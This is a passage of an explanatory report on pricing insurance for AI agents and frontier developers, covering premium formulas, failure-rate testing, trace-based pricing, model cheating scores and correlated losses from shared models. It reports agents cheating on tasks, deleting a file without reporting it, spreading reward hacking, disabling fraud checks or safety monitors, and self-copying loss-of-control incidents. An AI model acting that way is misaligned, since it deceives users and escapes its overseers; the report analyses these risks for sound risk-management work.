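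| Probability | Chance of an incident in one conversation | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims | 1 in 200,000 |
| Exposure | How much the customer uses the agent | Usage records, or company size as a rough substitute | 5 million |
| System features | Adjustment for design and safeguards | Technical review | 0.8 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the line of business | The rules and typical losses of that business | 1.3 |
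| Accumulation loading | Charge for the chance that one cause hits many policyholders | Models of shared failures | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's own target | 10% |

The insurer should expect 25 incidents a year, which would cost $1 million at $40,000 each. The three adjustments multiply to 1.3, raising the expected cost to $1.3 million. Dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of about $1.44 million, or 29 cents a conversation.

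An insurer can reward safety through the adjustment for system features. Some defenses against prompt injection keep an agent's instructions strictly separate from the data it reads, which offers a firm guarantee. Others only screen for suspicious text, and an inventive attacker can get past them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for systems that use the first kind. They note that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

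But an insurer could easily count the same safeguard twice. If testers measured the rate of 1 in 200,000 with the bank's safeguards switched on, that rate already includes their benefit. Also multiplying by 0.8 would cut the premium from about $1.81 million to $1.44 million without justification. The sector adjustment has the same problem if the $40,000 comes from incidents at banks.

The formula is schematic and has no separate term for salaries, commissions, testing or claims handling. In the thousand-chatbot example, those costs, profit and the cost of capital made up a third of the premium. If they made up the same share here, the bank would pay $1.95 million. Red-team results are also hard to use for the severity term, because a red team looks for the worst possible incident and the formula uses the average one.

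### Three thousand clean conversations

The probability of failure is the hardest number to estimate. If testers hold 3,000 realistic conversations with the bank's agent and find no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level.

That is 200 times the rate in the example, and would mean 5,000 incidents a year and a premium of $289 million. The test result is consistent with both that premium and the example's $1.44 million. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing the test and would cost the insurer about $20 million a year.

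To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 200,000, meaning that the bank's agent succeeds more than 99.9995% of the time, the testers would need about 600,000 conversations without a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report the length of task that models complete even 99% of the time, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks and one broken task could distort the result.

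AI models can play the customers, so 600,000 conversations may be affordable. At 10 cents each, they would cost $60,000, or about 4% of the premium. Making the conversations varied enough is harder. If the testers write 600 scripts and run each one 1,000 times, they will learn little about situations outside those scripts. They also need a reliable way to identify failures, since missing half of them would halve the measured failure rate.

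A better approach may be to split the probability of a claim in two. For example, the agent might make a serious error in 1 of 1,000 conversations, and 1 in 200 of those errors might lead to a claim, which gives a claim in 1 of 200,000 conversations. Errors that occur in 1 of 1,000 conversations are common enough to count in tests, but 3,000 conversations would still be too few to estimate the rate precisely. Three errors in 3,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340, and the premium would vary by the same factor. No test, however, can show what share of errors lead to claims.

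Once the policy starts, real use soon provides more evidence than the test did. The bank's agent handles 600,000 conversations in about six weeks, and the insurer could search the logs for serious errors long before any lawsuit arrives. In the meantime, the policy limit caps the insurer's loss if it has misjudged the risk. With a $5 million limit for the year, the most it can lose on the bank is about $3.6 million after the premium.

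### The price of a bad year

Apart from the accumulation loading, the formula bases the premium on average losses. The bank's 25 incidents of $40,000 each have the same expected cost as a 5% chance of a single $20 million loss, so both would get the same premium. The second is much harder to insure, because the insurer has to keep $20 million available for a loss that may never happen.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) captures the difference. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The CVaR is about $1.4 million for the bank's frequent small incidents and $20 million for the single large loss. If the insurer charges 10% a year for holding capital to cover the gap between the CVaR and the expected loss, the charge adds about $40,000 to the premium for the small incidents and $1.9 million to the premium for the large loss.

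*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) prices AI liability in roughly this way and shows that how a company tunes its model affects the CVaR. The paper studies models that sort cases into two groups, such as scans that need a follow-up and scans that don't. The model scores each scan and flags those above a chosen threshold as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. By the paper's figures, a missed cancer that goes to court costs close to $1 million, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care.

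Companies often choose the threshold that makes the fewest errors, which treats both kinds as equally bad. In an invented example, a model reads 10,000 scans, and one in ten missed cancers leads to a $1 million payment:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 200 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 91.0% |
| Expected cost | $1.24 million | $1.48 million |
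| CVaR (worst 5%) | $3.53 million | $3.16 million |

The high threshold is more accurate and cheaper on average, but it is worse in a bad year, when three or four patients sue.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that the CVaR penalty grows at least with the square of the distance from the best threshold, so doubling the distance at least about quadruples the penalty. They apply their model to AI-assisted mammography, using published costs. The most accurate threshold had a CVaR 77% higher than that of the best threshold in routine screening, and 297% higher in diagnostic use.

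The paper proposes that the insurer write the threshold into the policy. In its case study, the gain from buying insurance was 7% to 8% of the tail risk for firms that had already tuned their models well, and up to 105% for firms with badly tuned models. Much of the larger gain comes from changing the threshold, which a firm could do without buying insurance. Some firms whose thresholds were only slightly off were worse off under a strict rule, so the paper recommends some flexibility.

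An insurer that dictates the threshold may also choose one that suits itself. If it pays for lawsuits but not for follow-up care, it will accept more false alarms than the hospital or its patients would.

The method also assumes that the insurer can see and enforce the threshold and that the data stay stable during the policy, conditions that agents rarely meet. For a model that gets steadily worse, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki find that only retraining, not moving the threshold, can restore the original tail risk. A conversational agent has no single threshold to set. The closest equivalent is probably a rule about which actions need a person's approval, such as refunds above $200. An insurer could treat that figure in much the same way, estimating how it affects losses in the worst 5% of years as well as average losses.

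### Pricing an agent from what it did

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prices insurance for agents from their traces, the records of the tools they used and the messages they sent. The same model might read documents for one customer and move money for another, so the paper prices each combination of customer, task and trace, which it calls an episode.

Software sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly any loss could be blamed on it. It multiplies the other scores by the first, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk, however sensitive the file. To estimate the expected claim, the software combines the average and worst action scores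 with the value of the customer's assets and the policy terms. The premium is that estimate plus a markup and a charge based on CVaR. Every step follows written rules, so a customer who disputes the price can see how the insurer reached it.

The main pricing result comes entirely from simulated data. Xu and colleagues generated 25,000 episodes for four kinds of customer. When they charged one price per model, the average error was $17,700 per episode, and low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. Pricing by trace cut the average error to $569.

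The paper's own rules determine each episode's "true" loss, and the trace-based price uses the same information, so the $569 shows only how well the method reproduces its own assumptions. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but the reviewers had no insurance claims to compare them with. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review doesn't confirm the size of the losses and that nobody should use the results as actual rates.

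A second test used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks done by agents, but the customers and dollar losses came from the paper's scenarios. A trace-based rule that sent the riskiest episodes for review before the damage was done cut the CVaR by 72% and intervened in 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same CVaR but had to intervene in 51.3%. These results depend on an assumption about how much loss a review prevents.

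The risk score also did only moderately well at predicting real failures. On 5,000 coding traces, it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions reached 68%, but it is harder to explain to a customer.

An insurer also has to quote a price before the agent has done anything, so Xu and colleagues use past traces from agents in the same role. They show that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of features that describe a trace. If the insurer records 5 features per step for a refund agent that takes at most 20 steps, each trace has up to 100 features. An agent with 50 features per step and up to 500 steps has up to 25,000, so the insurer might need 250 times as many episodes. They conclude that insurers can use this method to price an agent with a fixed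 job and limited permissions, but not a general-purpose agent.

The simulated insurer didn't stay solvent even with accurate prices. A heavy charge for tail risk raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

### What a cheating score might be worth

If insurers can't get traces, they might at least price by model, since models certainly differ. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report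 it, which could easily lead to an insurance claim.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is 78 times the lowest. If claims rose in proportion, an agent that cost $10,000 to insure when built on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $785,000 to insure when built on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

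No insurer should charge that yet, because nobody appears to have compared these scores with insured losses. There is some reason to expect a connection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

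The small differences between the leading models may mean very little, however. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in just one of them gets 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the gap between 4% and 60%.

The ranking also depends on the test. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published cheating rates for five models on hacking tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% to 9.1%. Gray Swan, however, found OpenAI's best model ahead of Anthropic's. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an insurer that gave Anthropic's customers a discount in July might have had to reverse it in December. AISI adds that its automated monitor may miss some cheating, so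 the true rates could be higher.

An agent's teammates can matter more than its own test score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Two policyholders using the same model could therefore have very different risks if one runs a single agent and the other runs a team of fifty.

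Most misbehavior also does little lasting damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents users reported in public posts. An AI classifier judged that 40.7% did no real damage, 38.1% caused a recoverable loss, and 3.4% caused severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the true share of severe cases is probably lower because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a harmless shortcut. Only 6% of the incidents involved reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Gray Swan's test measures. Far more involved agents that did more than the user asked or destroyed something.

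For now, a cheating score is best used as a modest part of the system-features adjustment. The insurer would add a surcharge for models that cheat in half their runs, but treat cheating rates of 1% and 4% the same. An insurer that records which model version each policyholder uses could check within a few years whether the surcharge was justified.

### Counting conversations without reading them

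Exposure should be the easiest term in the formula to measure, since computers already record it, but insurers usually estimate it from a company's size or revenue. Suppose a second bank has the same revenue as the first, but its agent handles only 50,000 conversations a year. At 29 cents a conversation, it should pay about $14,400. If the insurer charged both banks the same price, each would pay about $730,000, and the second would refuse.

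Spending on AI isn't a reliable guide to use either. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) studies software subscriptions from the seller's side and finds that use comes in bursts, with many customers using nothing in some months. One subscriber to a Claude Code plan costing either $100 or $200 a month ran up about $1,800 of use, at metered prices, in two days.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage data from the companies that supply the models, much as some vehicle insurers collect data on driving. These companies can see the number of requests, which model version a customer runs, whether its content filter is on, and how often an agent makes payments or changes other systems. The last of these is probably the most useful. An agent that sends a $20,000 payment poses a greater risk than one that summarizes a long report, even though it processes far less text.

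A full trace from a bank's agent may contain customers' names, account numbers and complaints, along with the bank's instructions to the agent, while a count of requests reveals little about customers. An insurer that collected traces from hundreds of companies would be an attractive target for hackers. Policyholders would also worry that the insurer might search the records for a reason to refuse a claim, or that someone suing them could demand a copy. The law may prohibit a hospital from sharing its traces at all.

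One compromise is to calculate the risk score on the customer's own computers and send the insurer only the result. Fixed rules like those of Xu and colleagues would suit this, because an auditor could rerun them on a small sample of traces and check that the scores match. Local scoring would also work for companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, where no outside supplier can see how the models are used.

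## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

The premium for the bank's agent included a loading of 1.25 for accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. The insurer can't determine that figure by testing the agent, because it depends on which models other customers use. If 300 of them use the same model as the bank, one bad update to it could lead to 301 claims in a week.

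Kevin Kalinich, of the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company. According to Leung and colleagues' account of the interview, he said they could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a similar warning from Gallagher Re that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that such losses are hard to model with existing methods. A hurricane is easier to handle because it strikes one region, and an insurer can limit how many houses it covers there. Both firms are brokers and earn more when insurers buy more reinsurance, but simple arithmetic supports their concern.

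### What policyholders have in common

Most businesses that build on AI rent a model from one of three providers. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in December 2025 Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. The estimate comes from a survey of about 500 US decision-makers, weighted by how heavily each company uses AI. Tully, Redfern and colleagues work for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested substantially in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025).

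Trout and colleagues rely on this estimate when they say three providers account for over 80% of deployments. But the estimate measures spending, much of which may come from a few heavy users, so the share of policyholders who depend on each provider could be quite different. The shares also change quickly (OpenAI had 50% in 2023), so an insurer would do better to ask its own applicants which models they use.

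A provider can cause trouble without an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had become sycophantic and reinforced some users' delusions. A provider might also retire a model that many businesses rely on, forcing them all onto a replacement they have tested less.

Trout and colleagues point to two things that limit the damage: each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup works well in an outage, because the software can detect at once that the model has stopped answering. It is less useful if the model keeps answering but gets more refund questions wrong, because the developer won't switch until someone notices the errors.

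Policyholders that use different models may still share a cloud service or a software tool. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, but they caught it before it caused a major loss. Ordinary software has already caused losses at many companies at once. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in direct losses in 2024.

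Some weaknesses affect nearly all models. The same jailbreak may work on several of them, and a malicious instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. Researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major insured loss. Developers also rebuild much of their software every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread than asbestos did.

A court ruling can increase losses for many policyholders at once, even without a technical failure. If an appeals court ruled that a company must honor whatever its AI agent promises, every insurer with retail customers would face larger claims, whichever models those customers used. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse.

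The least understood source of such losses is interaction among AI agents. Suppose dozens of retailers use purchasing agents that watch the market. One agent reads a false rumor of a shortage and buys extra stock. The others take the rising price as confirmation and buy too. Each agent responds sensibly to what it sees, but the retailers all end up with overpriced stock. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes in a similar way. Trout and colleagues guess that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full time.

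### A thousand policies and one shared model

Suppose an insurer sells a thousand policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year, or $100 million. Total losses would exceed about $190 million in only one year out of 200. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a year about that bad.

Now add a 1% chance per year of an upstream failure, a fault at a supplier on which many policyholders rely, that costs 30% of them $10 million each. From a single customer's point of view, little has changed, since its chance of a loss has risen from 1% to 1.3%. The insurer's position is very different. If holding capital costs 10% a year, as in the earlier pricing example, the figures are roughly:

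| | Independent losses only | With the upstream failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $100 million | $130 million |
| 1-in-200-year total | $190 million | $3 billion |
| Capital needed above the expected total | $90 million | $2.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $9 million | $290 million |
| Price per policy before expenses | $109,000 | $420,000 |

Expected losses rise by 30%, but the price nearly quadruples. The bank's loading of 1.25 would be far too low for this insurer.

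Selling more policies doesn't protect the insurer from an upstream failure either. When losses are independent, the total becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows, a rule that Gomes applies to software subscriptions. With 10,000 independent policies, the insurer would need about $27,000 of capital per policy instead of $90,000. With the upstream failure, it would need about $2.9 million per policy at either portfolio size, because the failure would still hit 30% of the policies.

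The example is pessimistic in assuming that a loss strikes 30% of policies at once. Three providers hold 88% of the market, an average of 29% each, so this means that nearly every customer of one provider suffers the full $10 million loss. If only a tenth of those customers did, the 1-in-200-year total would be about $400 million.

The result also depends heavily on the probability of the upstream failure, which nobody knows. If the failure happens once in 250 years instead of once in 100, it is too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year total, which drops from $3 billion to about $210 million. An insurer that set its capital by that standard would charge about $122,000 per policy and could still lose $3 billion. Businesses have used these models for only a few years, which is too short a record to tell the two probabilities apart. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of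 years, is safer here because it would still be about $2.5 billion.

### Which insurability conditions fail

Leung and colleagues examined upstream failure in a May 2026 paper that maps what they call the insurability frontier. Three people independently classified 1,430 pairings of a threat with an insurance product or exclusion as covered, silent, excluded, or lacking a public position. They settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers used AI models to help find and check evidence, which came from public sources such as product pages, regulatory filings and trade news, not from signed policies.

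They found no product that covers the accumulated loss when one model fails many policyholders. They classed AIUC's policy, a Lloyd's syndicate's policy for autonomous systems and standard cyber policies as silent on a single customer's claim after such a failure, meaning that the policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it.

They then applied the six insurability criteria to the failure of a shared model:

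| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Customers can't predict or choose when a provider fails |
| Insurers can estimate them | Partly met | Providers publish incident reports, but serious failures are rare |
| They are independent | Not met | Every customer of the provider is exposed at the same time |
| The largest loss has a ceiling | Not met | The number of customers is large and growing |
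| The premium is workable | Not met | The full price would be more than buyers will pay |
| No intent or carelessness | Met | Customers don't control the provider |

These conclusions come from reasoning about the risk, so the lack of actual policy wordings affects them less than it affects the counts of covered threats. The failure of independence is hard to dispute, but the other two failures are less clear.

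Policy limits cap how much an insurer can lose, but they don't cap losses to the wider economy. A thousand policies with limits of $10 million each can't cost the insurer more than $10 billion. That is a loose upper bound, and it is more than a small insurer could pay.

Whether the premium is workable depends on who holds the capital. A specialist that insures only AI would need $2.9 billion for the upstream failure alone. A large reinsurer might already hold $3 billion for a hurricane with the same 1% annual chance. Both disasters would occur in the same year only about once in 10,000 years, so the same $3 billion could back both risks and still meet the 1-in-200 standard. The reinsurer could therefore charge much less, provided the AI failure didn't also damage its investments. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars,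 though with some strain. A $3 billion loss is well below that, and further still below the societal-scale losses that would need government support.

The last verdict may be slightly too favorable. Customers can't stop a provider from failing, but they can pay for a working backup, and full insurance gives them less reason to do so. An insurer could require a backup and ask to see it tested.

### Low limits and upstream exclusions

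For now, insurers contain accumulation risk mainly with low limits. If the insurer in the example cut its limit from $10 million to $1 million, the upstream failure would cost it $300 million instead of $3 billion. Each affected customer would bear the other $9 million. Munich Re also limits what it pays under each performance guarantee and requires regular reports. Leung and colleagues think these reports would help it notice a cluster of failures early.

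Insurers also exclude upstream failures, and Trout and colleagues recommend doing so for now. In the example, an exclusion would leave about a quarter of the customer's expected loss uncovered and cut the price by about three-quarters, from $420,000 to $109,000. Many customers would probably accept that trade if they understood it.

Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses from failures in the underlying model "such as hallucinations, outages, or systemic defects". But when a chatbot invents a refund policy, the underlying model nearly always generated the words. If read broadly, this exclusion could remove much of the cover that customers buy AI insurance for, including the hallucination cover that AIUC advertises. A narrower exclusion might apply only when the same fault affects a stated number of the provider's customers within, say, a month.

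One possible compromise is a sublimit, a lower limit for one kind of loss. If the insurer kept its $10 million limit but paid at most $1 million for an upstream failure, the price would be about $133,000. Leung and colleagues expect explicit sublimits and exclusions for provider failures to appear well before any government program.

Providers are best placed to prevent an upstream failure, but they accept little of the cost. They offer some customers protection against copyright claims, but Leung and colleagues doubt that providers will accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build. Gallagher Re similarly notes that AI vendors' contracts often leave the customer with the loss.

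### One loss or three hundred

Policies also contain aggregation clauses, which treat related losses as one and can favor either the insurer or the policyholder. Suppose an accounting firm's AI gives 400 clients the same bad tax advice, and the firm's policy has a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million per claim. If each client loses $100,000 and the claims count separately, the insurer owes $75,000 on each, or $30 million in total, up to any overall limit. If they count as one, it owes $1 million. But if each client loses only $20,000, every separate claim falls below the deductible and the insurer owes nothing. Combined, the claims total $8 million, and the insurer owes $1 million.

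An aggregation clause in the accounting firm's policy applies only to that firm's losses. The insurer's own reinsurance can combine losses from many firms. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay up to $1 billion for each event that costs the insurer more than $200 million, and an upstream failure causes 300 losses of $10 million each. If the losses count as one event, the reinsurer pays $1 billion. If they count as 300 events, it pays nothing, because each is below $200 million. If the provider released two faulty updates and each caused half the losses, the reinsurer might owe $2 billion.

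After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one insured event or two. Courts often look at whether losses happened close together in time and place. That is little help when a model fails in, say, forty countries over six weeks. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies define in advance what links AI losses, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

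### Why the cause may be impossible to prove

An upstream exclusion works only if a claims handler can tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the company using it. Suppose a retailer's agent pays $400,000 in refunds on orders past the 30-day limit. The provider had updated the model that month. The retailer's document search had sometimes returned an old policy with a 90-day limit, and its instructions told the agent to keep customers happy. Any one of these, or some combination, could have caused the refunds.

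Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator might separate them. The investigator would send the same customer messages to the model without the retailer's software, check which documents the agent had retrieved, inspect any training data the retailer had added, and see whether the retailer's instructions had pushed the model toward bad answers.

This test may not settle the matter. The 30-day limit is in the retailer's documents, so the investigator has to supply them, and the test is then no longer of the model alone. A model's answers to the same question also vary. If the bare model wrongly approves 3 of 100 refunds and the full agent wrongly approves 6, the difference could easily be chance. Even if it is real, the model and the retailer's setup both seem partly to blame.

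Evidence can disappear too. The provider may have withdrawn the model version that made the mistake, or a web page that misled the agent may have changed. In principle, an investigator could study the model's internal workings, but researchers don't agree on how reliable those methods are, and the provider would have to disclose trade secrets. A $60,000 investigation might be worthwhile for a $400,000 claim but not for a $30,000 one.

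In the United States, an insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that the exclusion applies. When the evidence is unclear, the insurer will probably have to pay.

The exclusion should be easier to enforce in the disaster it is meant for. If 300 policyholders using one model begin to have the same failure in the same week, and those using other models don't, that pattern is much better evidence that the model is at fault than any one company's logs. The insurer can see the pattern only if it has recorded which model each policyholder uses. It would also have to check that the 300 didn't all buy the same faulty application.

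### The loss scenarios so far

Insurers normally study accumulation with detailed scenarios. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, for example, have worked out how a cyberattack would spread and what it would cost. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that the industry still needed formal scenarios of this kind for AI. They want each scenario to define the event, trace how losses would spread from one company to another, and estimate the loss in a 1-in-100- or 1-in-250-year outcome.

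The Lloyd's Market Association has begun by listing 65 AI loss scenarios across ten classes of insurance. It asked its members about them in the 2025 survey that found underwriters fairly relaxed about their policyholders' AI risk. The 144 responses were enough to analyze only four scenarios, some of which had very few answers. Many respondents found the questions hard because they had little data on how policyholders use AI.

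One of the four is an AI malfunction that causes downtime and interrupts a business. Underwriters considered it the most plausible but rated the likely loss as minor. More than a third put it at around 15% of a typical policy limit, while a quarter thought it could reach the full limit.

Those answers concern one policyholder at a time. 15% of a $10 million limit is $1.5 million, which an insurer can easily afford. But if a shared model malfunctions and 300 such policyholders have losses at once, the total is $450 million. A scenario can therefore look minor to the underwriter of each policy and still be among the insurer's largest risks.

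Trout and colleagues believe accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, mainly because most systems still do narrow jobs, but they expect this to change quickly. They also say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, clouds and tools, so their assessment of the current risk is partly a guess. An insurer could start by recording the model, cloud service and backup behind each of its own policies, then adding up the limits that depend on each provider. In the thousand-policy example, this would reveal a possible $3 billion loss, even without an estimate of its likelihood.

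## Whether these methods extend to catastrophic risk from frontier models

A $3 billion loss from a shared model would hurt insurers, but they have paid more for damage from some hurricanes. Far larger losses could come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Trout and colleagues call a loss "societal-scale" if it exceeds about $50 billion. AIUC's limit is $50 million, a thousandth of that threshold, and Armilla's is $25 million.

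Insurers call a loss catastrophic once it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, while people who work on AI policy usually use the word for harm on the scale of a whole society. AI insurance could therefore grow a great deal and still fall far short of $50 billion. Trout and colleagues think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

Cover for catastrophes that a frontier developer causes looks harder to find. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports what insurers said in conversation about a law that made such cover compulsory. A few insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable.

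At 8%, cover of $300 million would cost $24 million a year. An ordinary cyber policy of that size, at the usual 0.05% to 0.5%, would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million. Before expenses, 8% is a fair price only if the insurer expects to lose the full $300 million about once every 12 years. Some insurers may expect that, but much of the price is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

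### Misuse, infrastructure failure and loss of control

In large-scale misuse, people use a model to do enormous harm. For example, a terrorist group might use one to help make a pathogen. For a sense of scale, Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than 200 times their $50 billion line.

Critical infrastructure could fail because of an attack or an accident. Criminals might use AI to shut down a power grid, or an AI agent that helps run the grid might make a mistake whose effects spread.

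Loss of control means one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts warn that this could end in human extinction, which no insurance could compensate for. Insurance is relevant only to smaller incidents, such as an agent that copies itself across company networks and takes months to remove.

The cost of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would depend heavily on how people reacted, and no test of a model can measure the losses from that reaction. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money. Lives and property account for $56 billion of that, and most of the rest came from frightened people changing their behavior.

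### Seven skills and what they relied on

In a pipeline review, Munich Re examines how a vendor builds and maintains a model for a use that both sides have agreed in advance. A general-purpose model has no such agreed use. A reviewer could still examine how the developer works, including who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who can stop a release, and how fast staff could withdraw a dangerous version. Bärnreuther asks whether a team could update a fraud model the next day, and a reviewer of a frontier model could ask whether the team could shut it down within the hour. This kind of review carries over well, though a developer can't withdraw a stolen copy.

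Underwriting from measured error rates requires frequent failures and an agreed definition of failure. A fraud detector encounters thousands of frauds a day, but no frontier developer has yet caused a societal-scale loss. An underwriter could measure the developer's safeguards instead. If testers stage 2,000 attempts by an agent to do something forbidden and the monitoring software misses 40, its miss rate is 2%. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how often agents attempt forbidden actions in real use and what happens after a miss.

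An auditor needs requirements that an outsider can check, and these could be written for a frontier developer. For example, an auditor can confirm that two people must approve any access to the weights, or that agents can't edit their own logs. AIUC-1 has no controls for companies that supply models, so somebody would have to write them. Writing them would be easier than knowing which controls prevent catastrophes. In other kinds of insurance, insurers gradually learn from claims which controls work.

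**Red teaming.** The red team could estimate the most damage the refund agent might do because the payment system capped its refunds at $5,000 a day. A frontier model has no equivalent cap, and testers can't release a pathogen to measure the harm. They can check whether the model gives dangerous advice, but judging whether a novice could act on it takes specialist and sometimes secret knowledge. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give insurers summary scores from classified tests, which no private evaluator could produce.

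An insurer can check a retailer's claims about its AI agent against the model supplier's records. When the supplier is the policyholder, the insurer loses this independent check. A frontier developer has far better records than a retailer, but the insurer would have to trust them or put its own inspectors inside the company.

**Claims investigation.** Trout and colleagues want investigators to trace an AI failure through the system's design, the triggering conditions, and the agent's own errors, and then to study the company's decisions, as air crash investigators do. These methods would suit an accident at a frontier developer. But insurers improve by investigating many claims, and the first societal-scale loss would already be a disaster. Trout and colleagues also warn that lessons can take a year or more to reach underwriters, by which time many are out of date.

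The insurers' **pricing** relies on having many similar policyholders. If there were five frontier developers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50 billion loss, the expected loss would be $500 million a year each. At a 0.1% chance, it would be $50 million. All five would go ten years without a disaster about 61% of the time at the higher rate and 95% of the time at the lower one, so a decade without a disaster would hardly help an insurer choose between the two prices. A policy limit would cap the insurer's loss, but somebody else would bear the rest.

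### The proving ground

Trout and colleagues expect the insurance market for ordinary AI agents to be "the proving ground" for insuring the companies that supply the models against extreme risks. They argue that both kinds of insurance need incident data, standards, audits, technical tests, monitoring and safety research. Insurers of frontier developers would have few customers, so they would put less effort into handling a high volume of business and more into preventing losses.

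Handling small claims is a sensible way for insurers to prepare for catastrophic risk. An insurer that has investigated a thousand agent failures will employ people who can read the logs, question a developer's explanation, and recognize a safeguard that was documented but never implemented. Training them on $100,000 refund claims costs much less than training them on a disaster.

Ordinary claims prepare insurers for catastrophic ones only to the extent that small and large failures have similar causes. Suppose a retailer's agent turns off a fraud check because it is blocking a refund. An agent inside an AI developer might turn off a safety monitor for much the same reason. Someone who had investigated the retailer's case would know what to look for at the developer, so ordinary claims may prepare insurers fairly well for some kinds of loss of control. They are poor preparation for bioterrorism,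 which does not resemble a refund claim. Infrastructure failures probably fall in between.

An insurer that covers thousands of agents built on one model takes on more risk if it also covers the model's developer, because a single failure could lead to claims under all of those policies.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear insurers managed without much claims data. Specialized engineers inspected the plants regularly, analysts modeled the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, and insurers pooled their money instead of competing. If that approach worked, an insurer of frontier models may need good engineers more than a long history of small claims.

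### How good were the nuclear insurers' prices?

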